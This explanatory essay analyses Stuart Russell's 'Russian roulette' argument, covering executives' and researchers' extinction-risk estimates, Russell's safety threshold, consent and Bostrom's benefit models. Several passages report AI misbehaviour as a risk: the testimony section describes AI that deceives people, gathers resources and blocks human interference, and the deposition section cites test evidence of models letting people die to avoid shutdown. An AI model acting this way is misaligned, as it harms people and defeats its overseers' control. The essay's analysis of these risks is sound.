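# Stuart Russell's "Russian roulette" argument against AI company leaders

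## What Russell argues, and where he has argued it

Stuart Russell is a British-born computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a prominent critic of the way companies develop artificial intelligence (AI). According to Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, he has studied AI for over 40 years, published one of the field's most authoritative textbooks in 1995 and founded a Berkeley research centre on AI safety in 2016. His Russian roulette argument is that companies building superhuman AI, given the risk their own leaders state, are gambling with everyone's lives without permission.

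Russell's argument is about the AI that companies are trying to build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across all the tasks that matter, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The border between the two is vague, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper that disagrees with Russell, declines to define either term precisely. Russell (2023) told a US Senate forum in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that the problem is AI's competence, not consciousness, just as a chess player loses to a program because it plays better.

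P(doom) is shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People use the term for different outcomes, so two people who both say "10%" may disagree a good deal about the future. Bostrom, for instance, uses it only for extinction. He adds that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not necessarily kill everybody, so the chance of building one could be higher than his p(doom).

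### The argument in steps

Russell usually makes his case in a sentence or two, to a journalist or a committee, so any numbered version is a reconstruction.

1. The leaders of the main AI companies say that their work has a large chance of causing human extinction. The figures Russell has in mind begin at about 10%. This is a claim of fact about what particular people have said, and anyone can check it against the record.
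2. That chance is far higher than people accept from other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear power or aviation. The comparison of numbers is factual. The idea that AI ought to meet the same standard is moral, and someone who expects enormous benefits from AI may reject it.
3. The people exposed to the danger, which is to say everybody, have not agreed to it. Nobody asked them; that much is fact. That somebody needed to ask is a moral claim, and the comparison with a gun leans on it heavily.
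4. Governments must therefore stop the work until its makers show that it is safe. This is a moral and political conclusion. It also rests on a factual assumption, which Russell's shorter statements leave unspoken, that governments are able to stop the work and that stopping it would not do more harm than letting it go on.

Russell takes the executives' risk estimates as given and argues from them, without relying on his own p(doom). This is effective because an executive who has put p(doom) at 10% can hardly call Russell an alarmist.

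Relying on the executives' own figures also has a drawback. An official who regards those figures as guesswork, or as a roundabout way of boasting about how powerful the products will be, can agree that people who believe them should stop and still see no reason for the government to step in. The executives' beliefs may determine whether they are reckless, but that doesn't establish how much danger the public is in. Russell's best reply is that the burden of proof falls on the builders, not the public: if they cannot rule out disaster, they must show that they can before going further. He pressed that demand throughout 2023.

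### The burden of proof, 2023

Six months after the release of ChatGPT, CNN (2023) interviewed Russell about large language models, the technology behind it. He compared training one to adjusting a trillion links in a chain-link fence until it predicts text well, after which "you hope for the best". He said that nobody, including the developers, knew whether such a system had picked up its own goals, and concluded that there was no way to show that these models or their successors were safe. He was not asking anyone to keep AI below human level, and compared it to aeroplanes, which go faster than people and may go as fast as their makers like so long as they are safe.

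On 25 July 2023, Russell testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists the other witnesses as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei told the senators that he would not have founded Anthropic if he did not believe that AI's benefits could outweigh its risks. Russell noted in his written testimony (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023) that all three witnesses had signed a one-sentence public statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He was already appealing to what AI's makers themselves had said about the risk, although the statement gave no probability.

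Russell also explained in his testimony why he thinks extinction is possible. He asked how people can keep power forever over machines more capable than themselves, and reminded the senators that Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, had expected in 1951 that machines would take control. Russell described two ways this could happen. A capable machine with a badly specified objective may block human interference, gather resources and deceive people to achieve that objective. A language model may absorb human goals as it learns to imitate what people write, and nobody can look inside it to see which ones. Russell also put the value of AGI at about 14 quadrillion dollars and called it a magnet that pulls developers harder the closer they get.

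He wrote that carrying on towards AGI with so little understanding was "likely to lead to unacceptable risk". He proposed a rule from other industries, where makers of nuclear plants, aircraft, medicines and even sandwiches must show that a product meets safety criteria before they sell it. He added, "If that's not possible, so be it." In the same document, he acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to write a criterion that would identify the systems posing a threat to human existence and no others. This is a large concession, because a regulator needs something to test against.

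According to Fortune (2023), he made the point more vividly that September by asking an audience at the CogX technology festival whether they would like to board a plane that nobody had ever tested. He also complained that decades of talk about regulation stifling innovation had lulled governments into inactivity, and he blamed technology companies for much of that talk.

The statement Russell wrote for the Senate's AI forum on 6 December 2023 is slightly harder in tone. In July he had said that further development was "likely to lead to" unacceptable risk, but now he wrote that it "presents an unacceptable risk". He put the onus on developers to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. The statement lacks a good part of his later argument, including any mention of permission or roulette and any estimate, his own or anyone else's, of the probability of extinction.

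The December text also has a mismatch between the danger Russell described, which came from further development, and his basic principle, which required developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it. A company could satisfy that principle by building a very dangerous system and not releasing it. Russell's July testimony had gone a little further by suggesting that governments might register large training runs, but he did not explicitly call for a halt to building AGI in either document.

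### The roulette image, 2024

Russell was not the only person to make the comparison with Russian roulette and may not have been the first. Bostrom names two other writers who used it, Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy, but he rejects it and prefers the analogy of risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Hunt and Yampolskiy's article in *Nautilus*, which called building superintelligence riskier than Russian roulette, came out on 2 August 2023, a week after the Senate hearing.

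Bostrom also cites "Russell, S. (2024)", which his bibliography identifies as remarks to a media roundtable held by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, ahead of its AI for Good summit. Bostrom says the event took place in Geneva on 18 April, but ITU's *AI for Good Media Roundtable* (2024) describes a virtual meeting on 17 April. ITU's account of the discussion, *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*, reports that Russell called it unacceptable for private entities to play "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain".

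A passenger on an untested plane has at least chosen to board. So has a player in ordinary Russian roulette chosen the risk when he loads one round into a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at his own head. Russell keeps the odds but points the gun at other people, which makes their lack of permission his central complaint. He also attributes a motive with the words "for private gain". His target has shifted slightly, from the release of unsafe systems to their construction. ITU reports him saying that the world badly lacks enforceable ways to prevent people from *building* them.

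In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a July 2024 talk to fellow safety researchers, Russell (2024) returned to aviation, using a fable instead of the roulette image. In the fable, the aircraft industry gives up on engines and breeds larger and larger birds until they can carry passengers. The breeders ask the US aviation regulator for a certificate. The regulator objects that in every test the birds have eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, so the breeders lobby Congress until the rules disappear.

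Russell aimed this at a defence he said he heard over and over from the industry: companies cannot make confident statements about the safety of their systems, so a law requiring such statements would hand the world to China. He answered that the companies had chosen a technology about which nobody can make confident statements, and that this is their problem, not the human race's. This is a good answer to the complaint that the standard is unfair, but a weaker one to the worry about China, which does not depend on whose fault the difficulty is.

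### Executives and governments, 2025 and 2026

On 4 December 2025 Russell gave a much fuller version on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. StationLM's *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett*, a page of quotations from the interview, quotes him as saying that greed is driving the companies on and that, "even according to the people developing the technology", the probability of extinction is "worse than playing Russian roulette". He pictured the developers coming into people's houses, putting a gun to the children's heads and pulling the trigger "without our permission".

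Taken literally, odds worse than Russian roulette mean a p(doom) above one in six, or about 17%. An executive who says 10% is describing slightly better odds than that. Russell's argument doesn't need the comparison, because a 10% chance of killing everyone would be intolerable in any other industry, and the comparison gives a hostile listener something easy to correct.

In the same month, he described AI company leaders rather differently. He told the interviewer Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, about a conversation with the head of one of the world's biggest AI companies, whom he would not name. Russell said this executive was frightened of what a machine running amok might do, but could not slow down because rivals would overtake the company.

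That portrait had become central to Russell's argument by 17 February 2026, when he spoke to the news agency AFP at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He said he believed that every chief executive of a main AI company wanted to disarm, but that none could do so alone because investors would fire them. Accordingly, his roulette remark, as reported in AFP's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, is aimed at governments. He called it "a total dereliction of duty" for them to let private entities play Russian roulette "with every human being on earth".

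This is more a change of emphasis than a change of mind. Russell had already complained about government inaction at CogX in 2023, and in New Delhi he still described the companies as the ones pulling the trigger. But the change affects the moral part of his argument. If greed drives the executives, the wrong is mostly theirs, and public shame might do some good. If they are caught in a race they would gladly leave, shame is irrelevant and the responsibility lies with whoever can change the rules. Both accounts can be true of the same person, who may profit from the race and also fear it. The evidence for the milder account is limited, though. Russell told AFP that some executives had given this account in public and others had given it to him privately, but nobody else can check the private remarks.

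In June 2026 a German news report, *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026), reported Russell's warning that humanity was losing control of AI. In 2023 he had spoken of entities that would "eventually" become more powerful than people.

### In court

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with its leadership, sued the company over its turn from a charitable mission towards profit. *Musk v. OpenAI* concerned promises and corporate structure, and Russell took part as Musk's paid expert. He gave a deposition (sworn testimony before the trial) on 2 December 2025, two days before the podcast appeared. On 30 April 2026 the judge barred testimony about extinction, so when Russell took the stand on 4 May he could not present the danger his public argument depends on, and the court did not have to weigh it.

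Musk, whose own AI business competes with OpenAI, was paying Russell as a witness. That is relevant to his testimony, but it does not explain his position, since he had made the core of the argument to the Senate in 2023, before Musk sued.

Taking executives at their word would be even harder for a court that did have to weigh the danger. If somebody sued to halt the development of the most advanced models and offered the company leaders' own warnings as proof, the judge would have to decide whether those warnings are evidence that the danger exists or only that the leaders believe it does.

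## The probabilities and the safety threshold

Of five executives whose names come up in Russell's interviews and testimony, only Dario Amodei and Elon Musk appear to have given a numerical estimate of their own, and neither said what period it covered. Russell nonetheless tends to treat the executives as a group with similar estimates. Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, who do not run AI companies, have been more specific. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Christiano, a safety researcher, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

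| Speaker | Date | Number | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | 17 September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Musk (xAI) | March 2024 | 10% to 20% | AI ends humanity | None |
| Altman (OpenAI) | May 2023 | None | Extinction | None |
| Pichai (Google) | 5 June 2025 | None; "pretty high" | Destruction of civilisation | None |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Early 2024 | None; "non-zero" | Unspecified | None |
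| Hubinger (Anthropic) | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Christiano (OpenAI Foundation) | 9 September 2026 | 4%; 15% | Irreversible loss of control | One year; three years |
| Christiano | 10 November 2026 | Maybe 20% | Death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year |
| Christiano | 16 November 2026 | About 10% | AI takeover | One year |

### The executives

Amodei gave his figure on stage in Washington, when an interviewer asked for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term, and he put the chance that things go "really, really well" at 75%. Since 25% and 75% leave no room for a middling future, he was probably giving a rough feeling for the odds. Summaries of Russell's December 2025 podcast interview, such as TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, present the 25% as a risk of extinction. That reading has some basis, because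 p(doom) usually refers to AI destroying humanity, but Amodei spoke more broadly of things going really, really badly, which would surely include a permanent dictatorship that most people might survive.

Musk has been more explicit about the outcome. CoinGape's *Elon Musk Continues AI Ambitions Despite Acknowledging 20% Risk to Humanity* reported that he told a debate audience there was some chance AI "will end humanity", and that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent deep learning, that the chance was 10% to 20%. By October 2024 he was giving the same range for a vaguer outcome, that AI "goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*). In July 2025 he said that AI would most likely be good, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

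Reports of Russell's interviews differ on Musk's estimate. Whitworth gives it as 20%, while TeamDay and Summify, which both summarise the podcast, give 30%. Neither summary quotes Musk saying 30%, and his two statements from 2024 go no higher than 20%.

Whitworth also lists Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, at 10%, which looks like a mix-up. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman said his own p(doom) was about 10% and asked for Pichai's, but Pichai didn't give a number. He said that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic, because a serious danger would give all of humanity a reason to work against it. This answer could help Russell's case, since Pichai is counting on people to act on the risk and Russell's complaint is that governments have not.

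Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, pointed out that leading researchers disagree about the risk and said it was "nonsense to put a probability on it", according to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*. But he added that the risk was above zero and worth careful research.

Whitworth gives figures for Amodei, Pichai and Musk, but not for Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has called AI a threat to civilisation. Altman's firmest commitment on extinction is his signature on the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that Russell cited to the Senate. Amodei, Hassabis, Hinton and several hundred others also signed it. A person could sign it while believing the risk to be one in ten or one in ten thousand. Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive, signed it too, and according to Fortune (2026), she said three years later only that the odds were "not zero".

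Russell therefore overstated the agreement in his deposition of 2 December 2025. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him mentioning an estimate of 25% and then listing Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Amodei, Pichai and Hassabis as "all in this range". Pichai had avoided giving a figure, and Hassabis had dismissed the idea of one. This is a real weakness in an argument that relies on quoting AI's builders against themselves. On the record, one chief executive has put the chance of a very bad outcome at one in four, another has put the chance of extinction at up to one in five, and the other three accept that the risk is real.

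### Two insiders and a resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a public post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". His complaint is close to Russell's, including the objection that private companies should not be making this decision alone. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes no probability from Coxon. Hubinger, who was staying at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". An interviewer on TPT, a public television station, later mistakenly credited the 10% to Coxon.

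Hubinger's figure suits Russell's argument better than any chief executive's because it is tied to both an outcome and a time period. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Christiano has given several figures for different outcomes. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes a lecture Christiano gave in Toronto two months later, in which he gave a chance of maybe 20% that, within a year, AI stops people from living normally because they are dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage. Six days after the lecture, Patel (2026) published an interview, *Paul Christiano*,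 in which Christiano called a takeover in the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

The lecture figure is the highest of the three for a single year, at least partly because it covers the most outcomes. If loss of control and takeover are roughly the same event, the rise from 4% to about 10% looks like a real change in Christiano's view. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. His most alarming number, close to 50% over three years, applies only if the companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

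None of these is a probability of extinction. Christiano has written that if people lose control of superintelligence "then most people could die", without saying whether they would or whether anyone would survive. In Toronto, he came closer to estimating the risk of death. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano told his audience there that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer accounts for about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so for this to be true of a typical Canadian, the lifetime risk of dying in an AI accident would have to be at least that high.

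Christiano said in the interview that he was speaking as a private citizen. He does not run OpenAI, but he sits on the committee that oversees its safety, and he has written that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

### Where 1 in 100 million comes from

Russell compares these figures with the highest yearly chance of extinction he thinks people would accept, about 1 in 100 million. He told Whitworth that if a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, then the acceptable chance of extinction must be somewhere between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He also based the limit on natural risks, saying in his deposition that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk "from asteroids and so on".

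Russell's nuclear figure is much stricter than the official targets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious core damage, and advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency have recommended 1 in 100,000 for new plants. The designers of some recent reactors calculate odds below 1 in a million, and Russell may have had those figures in mind. He is also inconsistent about the number, since Summify's version of the podcast gives the acceptable risk of a meltdown as 1 in a million.

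On the other hand, Russell is generous to the AI companies when he goes from a limit for meltdowns to one for extinction. He makes the limit only 10 to 100 times stricter, although the death of everyone on earth would be far more than 100 times worse than any meltdown. Making the American benchmark stricter by the same factor gives a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year.

Estimates of the natural risk of extinction vary about as widely. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall reasoned from the roughly 200,000 years our species has survived. They concluded that the yearly risk from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The true rate may be far lower. One of the three, the philosopher Toby Ord, gave his best guesses in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the risk from asteroids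 and comets at 1 in a million per century (1 in 100 million per year) and the risk from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000 per century (1 in a million per year). Russell's limit matches Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets and is a hundred times stricter than his estimate for all natural causes.

A threshold of 1 in 100 million is defensible, though it is at the strict end of a wide range. It is harder to argue that humanity has already accepted this level of risk, because nobody agreed to the risk from asteroids. Bostrom, who weighs AI's benefits against its dangers, would tolerate a far higher risk.

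### Yearly risk and total risk

Amodei's 25% estimate, if he meant extinction, is higher than the one-in-six (16.7%) chance of dying in Russian roulette. Musk's range runs from below that figure to above it.

A p(doom) is a total over however long the danger lasts, while Russell's limit applies to a single year, so these figures have to be converted to yearly risks before they can be compared with it. If the risk *r* is the same every year and the total over *n* years is *P*, the chance of surviving all *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 1 − *P*, which gives *r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). For a total of 25% over ten years, *r* is about 2.8%, which is about 2.8 million times Russell's limit and roughly the risk of playing Russian roulette once a year with a 35-chamber revolver.

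| Total risk | Spread over | Yearly risk | Multiple of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 years | 2.8% | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 100 years | 0.29% | 290,000 |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% | 1.05 million |
| 10% | 100 years | 0.105% | 105,000 |

Dividing 25% by 1 in 100 million without first converting it to a yearly risk gives 25 million. That is almost nine times too high if the danger lasts a decade and nearly 90 times too high if it lasts a century. The mistake is easy to make from Summify's table of Russell's figures, which lists a total risk of 25% to 30% next to a yearly limit.

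Russell seems to have avoided it. He told Whitworth that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". At a limit of 1 in 100 million, that means a yearly risk of only 0.1% to 1%. But he had just given a range of limits, and a single yearly risk of 0.1% would explain both of his multiples, since it is 100,000 times the looser limit of 1 in 100 million and a million times the stricter limit of 1 in a billion. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to just under 10% over a century. If he reasoned this way, he took one of the lower figures in circulation and spread it over a long time, so his multiple is cautious.

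Russell still chose the period himself, since Amodei and Musk gave none, and he also chose to spread the risk evenly across it. If most of the danger comes in the year or two after somebody builds superintelligence, the yearly risk is very low until then and very high afterwards, so an average describes it poorly.

The exact limit matters less. Even if Russell's threshold were a hundred times too strict and the right one were Ord's figure of 1 in a million a year for all natural causes, a 10% risk spread over a century would be about a thousand times too high. It would even be ten times the American benchmark for damage to a reactor core, an accident that may not kill anyone.

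### Whether the numbers mean anything

These multiples are meaningful only if the p(doom) figures are reliable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute that in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can get a probability by counting similar past events, by calculating it from a well-tested theory, or by using judgement. For asteroid impacts, astronomers can count craters and calculate orbits. AI researchers have no past cases to count and no theory that yields a number, so they must rely on judgement, and nobody can check a forecaster's record on an event that has never happened.

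Forecasters also disagree widely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the typical AI specialist put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while forecasters with strong records on other questions put it at 0.38%. Both groups changed their estimates little after months of debate. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should favour policies that help across many possible futures over policies that depend on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

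Their criticism applies to Russell's comparison. Engineers and astronomers have some basis for their numbers on reactors and asteroids. Dividing an executive's hunch by one of those numbers, as Russell does, makes the result look more reliable than the hunch it depends on.

Some experts think the risk is close to zero. *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* puts Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, at the optimistic end of the scale, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.999999%. A figure of less than 0.01% is attributed to LeCun, along with the remark that an asteroid is more likely to wipe people out. If the remark is right, AI already meets Russell's standard. But a risk of 0.01%, spread over a century, is a hundred times Russell's limit, and the sceptical forecasters' 0.38% is about 5,000 times the limit. People who talk in percentages rarely distinguish 0.01%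 from 0.000001%, so almost any number someone offers in conversation will fail Russell's test.

Insiders concede part of the objection. Christiano said his September figures were subjective beliefs that convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that inside an AI company a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

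When Russell was under oath, a lawyer asked him whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction. Russell called that "the right question" and said he could not tell where the widely quoted estimates came from. He could explain the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25%, for example, only as a best guess. In the same answer, he argued that people would accept a risk of something like 1 in 100 million a year, and that "nothing in what these CEOs and other experts are saying" suggests the risk is anywhere near that low. When the lawyer asked again, Russell said that giving a reliable percentage was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work.

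Russell's point that the experts haven't shown the risk to be low enough is a better argument than his comparison of p(doom) estimates with the safety threshold, because it requires no estimate, only the absence of a good reason to think the risk is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that nobody can calculate the probability doesn't help the companies against this argument, since a company that cannot calculate the risk cannot show that it is below 1 in 100 million.

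The same reasoning might rule out almost any new invention. Few inventors could prove to that standard that their invention won't end humanity, and nobody asks them to, because there is no particular reason to think it might. Russell therefore has to give a reason to think AI might. He told the lawyer there was qualitative evidence that AI systems value their own existence above human lives and would let people die to avoid being switched off. PC Gamer suggests that he may have been thinking of experiments by Anthropic. A model's choice in a test scenario is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do in the world, and it cannot support a figure of 10% or 25%. But it is enough to put AI in a different category from a new kind of battery. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that recent incidents had made the worry more than theoretical.

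Some people suspect that the figures are publicity. Axios reported that many took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at 2 trillion dollars. Marketing may explain some of what chief executives say on stage, but it is a poor explanation for what Hubinger, Coxon and Christiano have said and done. A company can gain from persuading investors that its product is immensely powerful, but Hubinger also admitted that the company has no plan for controlling it, which would be odd in an advertisement. Coxon gave up his job, and Christiano wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which would badly hurt their businesses.

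Russell's charge applies to an executive whose 10% is a sincere guess, even if the guess is poor. A man who fires at a stranger believing that one chamber in ten is loaded has done something terrible even if the gun turns out to be empty. If the executive made the number up to impress investors, he is guilty of deceit, but the roulette charge fails. Either way, a government that wants to justify stopping the work has to rely on the technical reasons for expecting danger and on the companies' failure to answer them.

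## Permission, benefits and the race between companies

People knowingly accept large risks, from heart surgery to mountaineering, so the size of a risk doesn't settle whether it is wrong to impose it. Russell's roulette comparison depends on the words "without our permission", but it leaves unclear what would count as permission from eight billion people. A public statement he signed in October 2025 comes closer to defining it. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in".

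### What would count as permission

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) compares Sam Altman with a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge. The driver would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, but he at least asks his passengers first.

Häggström thinks the informed consent that doctors ask of each patient cannot work for projects that affect everybody, such as AI. Each person would have a veto, so one refusal among eight billion would stop the project, and the same rule would have stopped most of the technology that made the world rich. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that anything weaker is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". If Russell meant consent from every individual, he would be asking for a permanent ban, which he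 says he does not want.

Elected governments could decide on everyone's behalf, but Häggström would accept that only after elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood it. His own historical example, the first nuclear test, suggests why. An elected government ran the Manhattan Project, but hardly any of its voters knew it existed. Before the test in July 1945, physicists on the project worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and thought this very unlikely, but in their report, dated 1946, they still called further work "highly desirable".

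Even a perfect American election would also leave out nearly everyone at risk, because Americans are about 4% of the world's people. In the later essay *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but no existing institution could hold that vote.

A limit can also be set without a vote, based on the risk that reasonable people would accept, as Russell does with his limit of 1 in 100 million a year. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from AI. He put his own at 2%, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. His figure is a total and Russell's is yearly, but Aaronson's is far higher even after adjusting for this. Häggström adds that 2% cannot be the limit for each new model separately. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would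 more likely be extinct than alive.

When reasonable people differ this much, somebody has to choose whose number to use, and that brings the question back to governments and voters. Russell's complaint is strongest as a demand for a public decision, which wouldn't require everyone to agree. He is right that no such decision has been made.

Häggström cites a British YouGov survey of 2,344 adults, which Perrigo (2025) reported in *The British public wants stricter AI rules than its government does*. The survey was conducted for the campaign group Control AI, and 60% of respondents favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. Later that year the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI risk, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only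 5% wanted fast development to continue as it was.

Campaigners paid for both surveys, and the American figure combines people who want to wait with people who want to stop forever. Bostrom could also object that asking people about banning a dangerous machine doesn't show whether they would accept the danger in exchange for a cure for ageing. But the results make it hard for a company to argue that the public has silently agreed to the risk.

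### Risks people already impose on each other

Drivers and airlines put bystanders in danger without their permission. American drivers kill about 7,000 pedestrians a year, or roughly 1 American in 50,000, and few people think this makes driving Russian roulette.

One reply is that AI poses a much bigger risk than traffic. A 10% chance of extinction spread over a century is about 1 in 1,000 a year for each person, roughly 50 times an American's chance of being killed by a car as a pedestrian. This is a good reply to an executive who believes the 10% figure, but it does not support Russell's threshold of 1 in 100 million, which is about 2,000 times lower than the pedestrian's risk. Someone who cares only about his own survival has no reason to be so much stricter about AI than about traffic. The stricter threshold has to be justified by whatever makes everyone dying at once worse than the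 same number of separate deaths.

Compensation is part of the answer. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people may impose risks on others if they compensate those they harm. Drivers, for example, carry insurance to cover the harm they cause. Human extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, or to learn from the mistake.

Russell's argument is harder to defend if shared benefits can justify imposing a risk. Hansson has argued that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Pedestrians, for example, are put at risk by traffic, but they also ride in cars and eat food delivered by lorry. AI companies promise benefits to everybody too, and if those benefits are large enough, the gamble might be to the advantage of the people exposed to it.

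### Bostrom's risky surgery

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, now argues that the benefits are large enough to justify the risk. He compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than to Russell's roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

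His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. If somebody launches one and it goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07%. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. With a probability *x* of disaster, launching now gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which beats never launching whenever

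*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

At a 25% risk, the average is 1,050 years, compared with 40. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. A 25% risk would still be below that limit, with an average of 45 years compared with 40.

The model takes a person-affecting view, counting only the effects on people who already exist. It assumes that life extension works and reaches everyone, and that the only choice is now or never. It also values a person's thousandth year of life as much as their next year. Bostrom concedes that most people don't value years this way, since few would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

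Delay is the more realistic choice, and here Bostrom is less hasty than the 97% suggests. In his next model, safety research reduces the risk each year while people go on dying of other causes. If *p*₀ is today's risk, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

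or zero if that comes out negative. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk today | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 1.6 years |
| 25% | Launch now | 2.8 years | 2.9 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Risk at launch after waiting | 32% | 19% | 3.4% |

In the middle column, the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to 19%, slightly higher than the risk in one round of Russian roulette.

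One of Bostrom's simplifications makes waiting look more harmful than it is. To get an average of 40 more years of life, he assumes that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die every year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, less than 1% of the world's population. Most of the deaths he is worried about come later, when people who are now young grow old. At the real death rate, someone starting from a 25% risk that falls by 10% a year would wait roughly a decade, until the risk was below 10%.

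In Bostrom's later models, caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, and so does caution about risking one's life. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished AGI to study, so he often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He says that none of this is a policy recommendation on its own.

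Russell doesn't deny the benefits of AI. Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, quotes him as saying that people might "even flourish" alongside AI with safety built in from the start. Russell and Bostrom disagree about how long to wait for such AI. If a 25% risk falls by 10% a year, it takes about 160 years to reach Russell's threshold of 1 in 100 million, by which time everyone now alive will have died. If it falls by half every year, the wait is about 25 years. People alive today could live to see AI that meets the threshold only if safety research makes very fast progress, or if someone finds a different way of building AI that removes most of the danger at once.

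### What the surgery comparison leaves out

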